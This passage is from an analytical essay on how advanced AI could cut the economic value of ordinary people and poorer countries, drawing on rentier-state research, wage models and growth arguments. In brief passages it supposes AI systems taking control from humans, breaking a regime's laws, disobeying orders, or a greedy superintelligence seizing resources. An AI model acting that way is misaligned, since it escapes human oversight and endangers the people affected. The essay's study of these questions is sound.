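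In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) use these two countries to show that existing theories contradict each other. Scholars of the Middle East expected oil rulers to buy their people's loyalty with generous services. Economists who modelled rulers' incentives expected the opposite, because a ruler with oil gains little from healthy, educated workers and may fear them.

Most statistical studies support the economists, finding that countries with more resource income have worse health and schooling. But most of these studies compare countries with the same income per person, and oil raises income. Equatorial Guinea therefore looks bad beside countries that grew rich in other ways, even though it would probably have stayed poor without oil. The few studies that avoid this mistake find that oil improves health and schooling on average.

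Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil-rich states provide generous welfare when they fear being overthrown. In the late 1960s, a left-wing rebellion in southern Oman adopted the goal of overthrowing the Gulf's monarchs, and Sultan Qaboos fought it with both soldiers and welfare. Oil revenue let him pay for both, whereas a poor government facing the same threat might have had to choose.

To see whether this holds elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog estimated how countries would have developed if no organised movement had tried to take over their central government. In the fifteen years after such a movement began, secondary school enrolment in oil-rich countries was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich countries without one. The effect on primary schools was less clear. Countries without oil showed no such benefit.

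The type of threat also matters to their theory. A movement that wants to govern the whole country competes for everybody's loyalty, so the ruler has a reason to improve services everywhere. Separatists want to leave, and better clinics may not change their minds. Governments usually respond to them by sending soldiers, and sometimes withdraw services as punishment.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the theory of rentier states to AI. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits, and because they can help decide who stays in power by voting or revolting. In their view, governments pay for schools and courts largely because these make citizens more productive, and technology companies offer free meals because their engineers could work elsewhere.

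Drago and Laine think that AI able to replace workers would be more like oil than the steam engine. Building it takes a lot of capital, so a few companies and states would probably control it, and they would need few people to earn money from it. Governments would then tax those companies instead of wages. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for government revenue that starts to look like Saudi Arabia's, which they say is 75 per cent from oil.

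Drago and Laine argue that people's preference for humans in some jobs may not keep those jobs funded. Most parents may well want a human teacher, but a government that gets no financial return from education has little reason to pay one. Companies would not need ordinary customers either, because they could sell energy, chips and robots to one another. A state that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

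They expect AI to weaken governments' incentives to invest in their people more than oil does. Oil can run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials. AI would not run out, and it could replace those soldiers and officials.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that rulers are selfish. It argues that states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to function. States need people to pay taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks losing the army. The people who interpret and apply the laws can use their judgment. Replacing any of these people with AI might look like a sensible way to save money or keep up with a rival, so citizens could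 lose most of their influence without anybody planning it.

On this account, the obvious remedy of taxing AI and paying everybody an income could make things worse. People would lose the influence they had as taxpayers, and the state would gain power over them because they would depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues also think AI systems themselves might end up with much of the control, whereas Drago and Laine worry mainly about the people who own the systems.

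Both arguments assume that the state remains strong. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, also consider what happens if it does not. They draw on a book in which Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally powerful. AI could push a country out of this corridor on either side. Better surveillance could produce a "despotic Leviathan" that nobody can resist. If companies, armed groups and individuals all had powerful AI, the result could be an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or provide services.

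People who lived on public support could suffer in either case. A despotic state could afford to pay them but might see no reason to, and an absent state might be unable to collect the taxes needed to pay them, even if it wanted to. Bullock and colleagues do not predict which kind of state is more likely, and they think AI could also make governments more responsive to citizens.

Drago and Laine discuss Oman but doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from governments with advanced AI. They argue that rulers could take back their concessions once the danger had passed, and that AI could help them detect plots early and put down uprisings with drones. Concessions may be hard to take back, though. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare programmes tend to last, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. That obstacle would matter much less if AI let a government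 stop people from rallying at all.

### Norway kept its taxpayers

Drago and Laine's main example of a country that avoided the resource curse is Norway. Its government invests its oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil, it had already been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. He doubts that countries without these advantages can easily copy Norway. Research they also cite supports him, finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

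Norway's example is encouraging for people in established democracies, but it tests only part of the argument about AI, because the state never stopped needing its citizens. Most of them kept working and paying tax, and by Drago and Laine's figure oil provides only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue. We do not know whether the same institutions would hold if wages, and the taxes on them, nearly disappeared.

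### Citizens and workers in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are a better match for a world with advanced AI, since their governments earn little from their citizens' work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the work in private companies. Many citizens have government jobs that exist partly to give them an income. Citizens also get free schooling and health care, and often help with housing.

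Employers in the Gulf need migrants much more than they need citizens, yet migrants have far fewer rights. Under a sponsorship system called kafala, a migrant's right to stay depended on one employer. For decades, most migrants could not change jobs without that employer's permission. Several governments have loosened the rules, and Qatar dropped this requirement in 2020. But migrants can almost never become citizens, and most must leave when their work ends. The power to withhold effort, which Wright thought protected exploited workers, is weak when an employer can easily recruit a replacement from Nepal or Bangladesh.

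How well these states treat people therefore seems to depend more on citizenship than on usefulness. The clearest evidence comes from the Bidoon of Kuwait, about 100,000 people whose families never obtained citizenship, often because they did not register when the country was founded. Many served in Kuwait's army and police until Iraq invaded in 1990, and many had lived there for generations, but the state still denied them most of the benefits citizens receive.

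Rulers may also treat citizens well because they fear them. A monarch can deport a troublesome migrant but has to live with his own subjects, who could support a rival or a revolution. Generosity also costs less when there are few citizens, as in Greenland. Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens. Saudi Arabia has about 19 million, and it tripled its sales tax to 15 per cent when the oil price fell in 2020.

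Governments can also revoke citizenship. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of theirs, including many women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. They also risked losing state jobs, pensions and other benefits. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of power over people who depend on the state.

### Are most Saudis and Omanis poor?

The Gulf states' generosity has limits, but a recent paper exaggerates them. In *Position*, which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue that governments living on AI income would lose interest in their citizens. As evidence, they claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

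This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for western Asia, estimated poverty among Gulf citizens in *Poverty in the GCC Countries 2010–2021*. The table combines its poverty rates with household figures from the trade publication OGN, converted here into dollars.

| | Citizens in poverty, 2021 | Poverty line, per household per month | Average household spending per month |
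|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 13.6% | $1,440 | $4,660 |
| Oman | 10.1% | $970 | $2,130 |
| Bahrain | 7.5% | $1,300 | $4,120 |
| Qatar | 0.4% | $3,840 | $12,540 |

These poverty lines are well above what most people mean by abject poverty. The lowest, Oman's, is about $4.60 per person per day, more than twice the $2.15 that the World Bank was using to define extreme poverty when the commission published its figures in 2023. Some analysts thought that the spending estimates were too high and that the poverty lines should take more account of free public services. Different assumptions could change the rates, but not by enough to raise the Saudi rate from one in seven to a majority.

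The claim fits Venezuela much better. In 2021 a survey by Venezuelan universities found that about three-quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty, after years of economic collapse and falling oil production.

The Gulf figures cover only citizens, which leaves out the people most likely to be poor. Most Gulf states publish no official poverty rates, but ESCWA's *SDG 1* (2020) notes that observers have found poverty there particularly among non-nationals. Gulf oil states have supported most of their citizens quite well while paying many of their workers very little.

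### Why foreigners are in a different position

Drago and Laine mainly consider what a state would stop doing for its own people. Foreigners have less of this to lose, because a strong power seldom had much financial reason to build schools for them. But they lack most of the protections that citizens of oil states have had.

Norwegians could vote for politicians who promised to save the oil money for them, and Omanis could join a movement to overthrow their sultan. People in a poor country can neither vote for nor overthrow a government on another continent. In Eibl and Hertog's terms, even if they fought back, they would not threaten to take over the strong power's central government, so its ruler would not need to win their loyalty by providing clinics.

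Oil states do give some money to foreigners. Norway spends about 1 per cent of its national income on aid, one of the highest shares in the world. After oil prices rose sharply in 1973, Saudi Arabia and other producers sent part of their windfall abroad, much of it to Arab governments whose support they wanted. Per person, these payments are much smaller than what the same states spend on their own citizens.

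Removing foreigners can also be easy. In 1990 the Saudi government, angry that Yemen had not backed it against Iraq, abruptly ended the privileges that let Yemenis live and work in the kingdom. Around 800,000 of them had to leave within a few months, although Saudi employers had depended on their labour. They had another country to go to, which made it easier to expel them. A state that replaced its migrant workers with robots could send those workers home in the same way, without worrying about who would do their jobs.

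A poor country's government could also live on rents if a strong power paid it for access to guarded sites like those around Angola's oil. In Equatorial Guinea, for example, foreign companies already pump the oil and pay the state, and neither the companies nor the president needs much from the rest of the population.

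## What advanced AI does to the value of people in poorer countries

Unlike Equatorial Guinea, which sells oil, most poor countries still sell something that depends on human work. Clothing factories in Bangladesh employ about 4 million people and earn more than four-fifths of the country's export income. Filipinos answer calls for American banks, and Nepalis build hotels in the Gulf. Migrants sent nearly $700 billion home to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, about three times what rich governments gave in aid.

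Workers like these keep L, the gain a strong power gets from people's labour, taxes and purchases, well above zero in much of the poorer world. Colonial taxes have ended, so L now consists mostly of cheap goods and services, migrants' work, and profits from selling to poor countries.

### How L could approach zero

Machines would first have to be able to do the work. AI already writes software and answers customers' questions, but sewing a shirt means handling cloth that stretches and folds, which robots still find hard. Machines would also have to cost less to use than some of the lowest-paid workers in the world. At the end of 2023 Bangladesh set the minimum wage in its clothing factories at 12,500 taka a month, then about $113. A robot that replaced one such worker for five years would have to cost less than about $7,000, including electricity and repairs, or about $20,000 if it worked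 three shifts a day.

There would also have to be enough machines. While computing power and robots are scarce, their owners will use them to replace the highest-paid workers, so many software engineers in California could lose their jobs before tailors in Dhaka do.

Purchases would fall along with wages. A Bangladeshi farmer who sells rice to a neighbour can still buy a foreign phone, but he pays in taka, which the phone company can spend only on things Bangladesh sells. If nobody abroad wants anything Bangladeshis make, the country can pay for imports only with minerals, land, loans or gifts. L could therefore fall close to zero while most people still worked, because they would be working for one another.

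### The cost of replacing a worker

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of work. He assumes that each task takes a finite amount of computing power, which includes the energy to run machines for physical work, and that the world's supply of computing power keeps growing.

Suppose that one unit of computing power can produce goods worth 50 cents a day, and that it takes 20 units to do a tailor's work. If she asks for more than $10 a day, her employer will save money by using computers instead. If she asks for less, other employers will bid her wage up to $10, because hiring her frees 20 units to produce $10 worth of goods elsewhere.

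Now suppose there are 1,000 such tailors and 80,000 units of computing power. The tailors are worth 20,000 units, so total output is $50,000 a day, and their wages make up a fifth of it. When the stock of computing power reaches 1.98 million units, output is $1 million a day. The tailors still earn $10,000 between them, but that is now 1 per cent of output. Restrepo shows that labour's share of income shrinks towards zero in this way without anyone's wage having to fall.

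Some people would still lose, however, and workers are in most danger when machines become unusually good at the one thing they do. If engineers found a way to copy sewing with 2 units of computing power, and nothing else changed, the tailor's wage would fall to $1 unless she could do other work that was harder to copy. If computers instead became ten times better at everything, her wage would stay at $10, because each unit of computing power would also produce ten times as much.

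The pace of automation also matters. If people know how to automate a job but computing power is short, workers leave it gradually. If computing power is plentiful and only the method is missing, wages can drop suddenly when somebody finds it. A country with many trades could probably absorb such a drop in one of them, but Bangladesh, which has one dominant export, would find it much harder.

Restrepo expects AI to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or food. Some other work, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, might stay with people, which could help countries with beaches or famous ruins. Wages for that work would still be below the cost of having machines do it, because otherwise employers would switch.

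Computing power has a long way to grow first. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. On those figures, matching 8 billion brains would take 80,000 to 8 million times that capacity. This is a rough guide, because AI may need far less computing power than a brain does for most jobs.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than before advanced AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If that output were worth more than their wages in the AI economy, someone could profit by arranging it, so competition would keep total wages from falling below their old level.

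Restrepo's proof is less reassuring for a poor country than for the world as a whole. The group in his proof contains every kind of worker in the same proportions as the whole workforce. A zone made up only of Bangladeshis would have many tailors but none of the foreign customers who used to buy their shirts. The zone would also need land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete for them with the AI economy. He expects any loss to workers as a group to be limited, because AI would help to expand the supply of both. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but a family without land would get only the wages.

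Restrepo assumes that employers compete for workers. If one employer controls all the remaining jobs, wages could fall much further, as they do in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion.

### Wages that do not buy enough food

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic about wages, mainly because land or energy could run short. Writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, he guessed that there is roughly a one in three chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below the level needed to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100 years. These guesses are not based on a survey or statistical model.

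The argument behind them starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

Suppose the exponents, which add up to 1, are 0.6 for labour (a), 0.3 for capital (b) and 0.1 for land (c). If AI increases the supply of labour a thousandfold and nothing else changes, each worker adds much less to output, and wages fall by about 94 per cent. If factories, roads and other capital also increase a thousandfold, wages fall by only about half, because land has not grown. Better technology could make up for that, and Barnett thinks it may well do so for years after advanced AI arrives. But he argues that technology cannot improve for ever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

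Hunger used to limit how far wages could fall. When wages fell too low, people died, workers became scarcer and wages recovered. An AI system needs only energy and hardware, so in Barnett's account wages could keep falling until they reached the cost of running a machine. More machines might also raise the price of the land that people need for food.

Barnett expects that people may live comfortably on investments, government support and charity even if their wages would not feed them. In poorer countries, few people own shares in AI companies and few governments could tax one, which leaves charity or payments from foreign governments.

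### What comparative advantage promises

Many economists answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's early nineteenth-century principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up the least to produce. On this view, people will always have something worth doing, however good machines become.

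Suppose a woman sews ten shirts a day and sells them for $1 each, and food for her family costs $4 a day. Robots then push the price of a shirt down to 10 cents, so a day's sewing earns her $1. She is now worse than machines at every job, but the gap is smallest in sorting scrap, which pays $2 a day. She takes that job and the scrap dealer gains from hiring her, as the principle of comparative advantage predicts, but her wage buys only half the food her family needs.

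Comparative advantage implies that people are better off trading than not trading, but they may still be worse off than they were under earlier trade. If the woman has a plot of land that yields $3 worth of food for a day's work, she can turn down the scrap job and stay at $3. If she has no land, she gets nothing without trade, so any wage above zero counts as a gain. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only as well as what they could get without trade. The free farmers in Domar's theory of serfdom would do tolerably well because they have land to fall back on, but Li's landless highlanders would not.

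Restrepo compares a world with advanced AI to trading with an enormous new country that has enough computing power to make some of everything. That country's costs set the prices everyone else must accept. A small country can benefit by importing medicines, pumps and solar panels at the machines' low cost, but it is unclear what it can export in return.

### Losing the first rung

*We may miss the sweatshops*, a 2026 essay in the American online magazine The Argument, considers how the fall in demand for labour would affect the world's poor. Britain industrialised through textiles in the late eighteenth century, and nearly every country that later grew rich began the same way. Sewing needs simple machines and many workers, so very poor countries could start there and move on to more complicated goods. Each newcomer could import methods and money from the countries ahead of it and sell to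 their customers. As a result, Japan grew faster than Britain had, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster than South Korea.

Customers in rich countries made this possible because they gained from cheap labour abroad. Some people will pay extra for a human yoga teacher, but hardly anyone cares who made their socks, so the essay argues that robots will take the whole market if they can make socks for less.

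Migration would lose its main political support at about the same time. Americans who favour immigration usually argue that migrants work, pay taxes and claim few benefits. Even Donald Trump, who has restricted immigration, increased the number of seasonal guest workers. If employers no longer needed migrants, letting them in would mean supporting them at voters' expense, which has never been popular. The Gulf monarchies already tie admission to work and almost never let migrants become citizens.

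Poor countries could still sell minerals. A mine run by robots needs a permit from the recognised government but hardly any local workers. Whoever seized the capital city could sign the permits and keep the money. The Argument warns that this could lead to repeated coups and mass killing. The danger resembles what Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse, except that the machines belong to foreigners.

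The essay is probably right about what would follow if robots could sew more cheaply than the poorest workers, but it offers no evidence that they soon will. Countries can also grow rich without factories, as Botswana did by mining diamonds, which takes few workers. But Botswana had only a couple of million people and an unusually honest government, and few poor countries have both.

Many of the very poorest people have never had much economic value to rich countries. A subsistence farmer in Niger makes nothing that a rich country buys, so L is already close to zero for that farmer. Advanced AI could remove the prospect that the farmer's children will be worth employing or selling to, as Bangladeshis and Chinese became. Jamaican slaveholders in the 1820s fed children because they expected to need them later. Investors who lend to poor countries also look ahead, and without that prospect they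 would have less reason to lend.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

L can also become unimportant without falling. If a strong power's economy grows a hundredfold while its gain from a poor region stays the same, a gain that was 1 per cent of its income becomes 0.01 per cent. Tom Davidson of Forethought examines how far this could go in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

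Today a country that doubles its output cannot quickly double its workforce. With advanced AI it could spend the extra output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. Davidson thinks growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, and describes this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the time elapsed, and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If k is 0.01, an economy that starts at 4 initially grows by 4 per cent a year, and one that starts at 1 initially grows by 1 per cent.

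| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 86% |
| 20 | 20 | 1.25 | 94% |
| 24 | 100 | 1.3 | 99% |

The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 25, so it can describe only a limited period before some kind of shortages slow growth.

Restrepo finds no such explosion. In his model, computing power and output both grow steadily, even when AI does the scientific research. He and Davidson disagree mostly because he takes the growth of computing power as given, while Davidson expects a richer country to add computing power faster. If growth stays steady and equal in both countries, the larger economy keeps its lead without widening it. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth very much.

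Trade weakens the argument further. Countries that trade freely grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded among themselves, their bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than 50 per cent of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might pass that threshold by leading in AI. Britain's output grew about eightfold relative to the rest of the world's during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain would raise the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than 50 per cent.

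Members of such a bloc might hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this worry, and that the government of a single dominant country could stop its own regions from splitting off.

Davidson has more doubts about keeping technology secret. Rivals can hack a company, buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the answers of a leading model. He notes that even a chart in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, and their government would have to stop them, which would hurt its own economy. Davidson tentatively concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely case is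 a US-led alliance that extends its controls on AI chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A single company could in theory do the same. If it owned $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson considers this unlikely because he expects such capital to take about a year to double at first, though he has since come to see faster doubling as more plausible.

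The 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income together produce less than 1 per cent of world output, so neither bloc would need them in order to pass 50 per cent. Either bloc might still want them for their minerals, or to keep them from the other.

### Producing for themselves

A country that can make what its people need with its own machines has much less reason to care whether L is zero. If a town buys one robot, and every robot earns enough in a year to pay for another, the town has two robots after a year and about a thousand after ten. The Argument concedes that cheap AI could help poor countries build industries for their own customers. Poor countries have needed to climb the development ladder to acquire technology and capital, and AI might supply much of the expertise almost for free.

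AI models also spread far more easily than factories. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) lists several that anyone can download and adapt, including China's Qwen and Kimi and France's Mistral. Small models can run on a phone without an internet connection. One of these, Nuru, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than the officials who advise farmers. In Ghana, the mathematics tutor Rori teaches by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a year's worth of extra learning, at about $5 a pupil.

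Other trials had worse results. An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya helped only those that were already doing well. In Nigeria, a medical system trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests. An AI tutor or adviser is also less useful if the people it trains can't find paid work, although a farmer who saves a crop with its advice can still eat it.

Location also protects some countries. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to build robots with German machines. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German owners could keep most of the profit, and the robots would start out on German soil. According to the World Bank, developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of the hardware that AI systems need, but the largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. A country with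 no factories gets little of this protection. Its minerals also stay where they are, but they raise R, the value of the place, without giving anyone a reason to employ its people.

The remaining argument is about how quickly AI will affect society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. AI may speed up the discovery of a new medicine, but clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where errors endanger lives, use lags decades behind invention.

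The argument that slow institutions delay the adoption of AI is persuasive for hospitals and courts. But a clothing factory can buy sewing robots without anything like a clinical trial, and a bank can replace a foreign call centre when the contract ends. Slow institutions may therefore protect the job of a nurse in Ohio for much longer than that of a telephone agent in Manila. Poor countries' own institutions also tend to be slow, which delays benefits such as cheap AI tutors and crop advice.

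### AI use and jobs in 2025 and 2026

AI has spread faster than earlier inventions. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The poorest countries were still far behind in April 2025, according to the World Bank.

| Country group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | Jobs that generative AI could automate |
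|---|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25% | 14.2% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% | 4.5% across all three groups |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% | |
| Low-income | 0.7% | |

These percentages cover only people who are online, and in low-income countries most people are not. Firms in the better-connected developing countries have adopted AI faster. In 2026 about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand were using AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The survey left out businesses with fewer than five workers, where most people in poor countries work.

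The low figure for jobs at risk is good news for the next few years. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) adds that AI could make people more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich ones. But both estimates cover generative AI, the kind that writes text and computer code, and give very little information about the effects of robots. Farm labourers and tailors count as safe because a chatbot cannot weed a field or sew a sleeve, but better robots could do both. The World Bank warns that as robots learn to do complex tasks, low wages may matter less in manufacturing, which would make it harder for poor countries to create jobs through exports.

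The first losses have appeared in office work. On one large website for freelancers, the number of jobs that clients outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. In India, advertisements for office jobs that AI could do also fell, mostly those for beginners. Other studies find no measurable effect of AI on outsourcing, and some suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive. One website is weak evidence for a whole industry, particularly if some of its clients have moved elsewhere.

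Poorer countries may feel the losses from AI before the benefits. *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes research by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank on 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers. People in jobs that AI could automate tend to be online already, so it can reach them quickly. But according to Dawn, many of those whose work it could improve have no reliable internet connection.

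Poorer countries would catch up more slowly even in the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for AI in the 2020s. In that scenario, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Both groups would grow faster, but developing economies would take about 55 years to double in size relative to advanced ones, compared with about 25 years at the old rates. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to wider use of AI in rich countries, which poorer countries could in principle match.

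The poorest countries have the least money to do so. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that World Bank economists expect these countries to enter the period with heavy debt and weak investment. In 2024 about a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and two-thirds had no consistent internet access. Nearly nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text, so many of them could use an AI tutor only if it spoke a language they knew.

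## What advanced AI does to the cost of force and of support

If people's work and purchases became worthless to a strong power, how it treated them would depend largely on the costs of governing them (C), removing them (D) and keeping them alive (S). Advanced AI could lower all three. A lower S would make it easier to be generous, and a lower D would make it easier to take their land.

### Soldiers who refuse

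In April 1930, protests broke out in Peshawar, in what was then north-west India, and two platoons of Indian soldiers refused to act against the unarmed crowds. Britain pulled its troops out of the city and needed about ten days to regain control.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will no longer face this kind of refusal once machines replace soldiers and police. Human forces can also restrain a government without refusing any order, by standing aside while others overthrow it.

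Empires often avoided these restraints by recruiting soldiers from elsewhere. At Amritsar in 1919, General Reginald Dyer ordered troops from other regions, including Gurkhas from Nepal, to fire on a peaceful crowd. They obeyed, and killed at least 379 people by the official count. People under foreign rule could therefore hope that soldiers would refuse such orders, but they could not rely on it.

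Soldiers have also been witnesses. Americans learned about the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam largely because Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier, heard about it from men who had been there and wrote to Congress. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. The companies that supply the AI may not notice unlawful uses, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how officials use it.

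*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Dictators control people with rewards and punishments, but these do not work on AI systems, which have no feelings. If a regime relied on AI systems, they could break its laws or undermine it while its redundant citizens grew angrier.

This could be right about the danger to dictators, but it gives their victims little reassurance. A soldier who refuses to shoot has usually seen whom he would be shooting at. A drone that doesn't follow its orders might hold its fire, but it might also attack the wrong village. Developers can also test a model and replace it if it fails to follow orders, which is much easier than replacing an army.

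Designers could build the ability to refuse orders into the system. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that robot police might obey only the president, or might also answer to a parliament or the voters, and that this choice could be very hard to change later. None of these represents foreigners, so a robot army that obeyed an elected parliament could still remove a foreign people from their island if parliament ordered it to.

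### What occupation costs

The United States spent about $2 trillion on the war in Afghanistan over twenty years, about $100 billion a year. The Afghan economy produced about $20 billion in a good year. Keeping one American soldier there cost about $1 million a year. If machines could occupy the country for a hundredth of the price, the occupation would cost about $1 billion a year, which revenue from a few productive mines might cover.

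Besides money, the United States needed an Afghan government that could survive on its own, and it failed to build one. Cheap surveillance would help an occupier find armed opponents, but it would not make people want to be governed. A power that wanted only the land would have an easier task because it would not need the inhabitants' support. AI may therefore cut D by more than it cuts C, which is the condition under which a new weapon favours removal.

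Weaker countries can use cheap machines too. Ukraine has hardly any navy, but its missiles and sea drones drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea. Where defenders can buy or build such weapons, AI could raise C and D for an invader. The poorest regions would mostly have to get such weapons from a rival of the power threatening them.

D also includes the penalties that outsiders impose, such as sanctions and lawsuits. AI does not obviously make these easier to bear, unless the strong power grows so rich that it no longer cares about them.

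### Trade instead of conquest

The United States could probably conquer many of its weaker neighbours, but it trades with them. The economist Garett Jones uses facts like this to argue against the fear that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would destroy humanity. Very strong and very weak parties already coexist, and the strong usually find trade more profitable than war. Jones sees no obvious reason why an even stronger party would behave differently.

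The usual reply is that trade pays better than conquest because people are the most valuable thing a country has. Workers receive a little over half of the world's income, while oil, gas and minerals bring in only a few per cent. Americans buy roughly $500 billion of goods a year from Mexico, and most of the value of those goods comes from people working in factories and on farms. An invader would struggle to control these people and would destroy much of what it came for.

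If advanced AI made wages collapse, most of a poor country's value would lie in its land, energy and minerals, which an army can take intact. An invader could put its own machines to work there and lose almost nothing if the inhabitants left.

Settlers in Ohio and California behaved much as this reply predicts, so it is a strong objection to Jones. But the value of people does not fully explain today's peace. Conquering productive people can be profitable if the conqueror is ruthless enough. Between 1940 and 1944, Germany took roughly a third of what occupied France produced. Alliances, nuclear weapons and the general belief that annexation is wrong also discourage conquest, and they would not disappear just because wages fell.

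Thompson (2025) makes the case for restraint more formally in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, identifying three situations in which a greedy superintelligence would hold back from taking everything.

- If people can flee to a rival, competition for them limits how much anyone can take.
- If one ruler controls everybody, it has a stake in everything they produce, so it does better to tax them for years than to rob them once.
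- If the ruler has no long-term stake, people can still threaten to withhold what they would have produced later, so it pays them.

All three depend on people producing something the ruler wants. Thompson's reasoning fits Java well, but it would not have helped the Chagos islanders.

The online essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares people a state does not need with horses, which comparative advantage did not keep alive once their work was worth less than their hay. The comparison is too pessimistic about people who can vote, sue or shoot back, because horses could do none of these things.

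Shulman also relies on people being able to emigrate. He thinks even a nasty regime with no use for its people might let them leave, since it would lose little by doing so. That would protect them only if another country let them in.

### How cheap support could become

The cost of keeping people alive could fall much faster than the cost of governing them. Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, giving 1 per cent of it to foreigners would be enough to provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth.

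Giving $500,000 each to 8 billion people takes $4 quadrillion. Sixteen doublings multiply a sum by 65,536, so for 1 per cent of billionaire wealth to reach that amount, it must be about $61 billion today, which implies a total of about $6 trillion. If that wealth doubled every six months, the sixteen doublings would take eight years. If it grew by 3 per cent a year, they would take about 375 years.

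Ending extreme poverty would take far less. Today's $61 billion would give the world's poorest 800 million or so people about $76 each. After four doublings, it would give them about $1,200 each, more than many of them now live on in a year.

The arithmetic is sound, but the wealth would help people only if it bought more of what they need and billionaires wanted to give it away. A fortune that grew 70,000-fold because AI shares had soared would not buy 70,000 times as much farmland. Laine is more worried that most people would lose any power to change their situation. He also expects governments to struggle to extend a basic income to people who are not their citizens.

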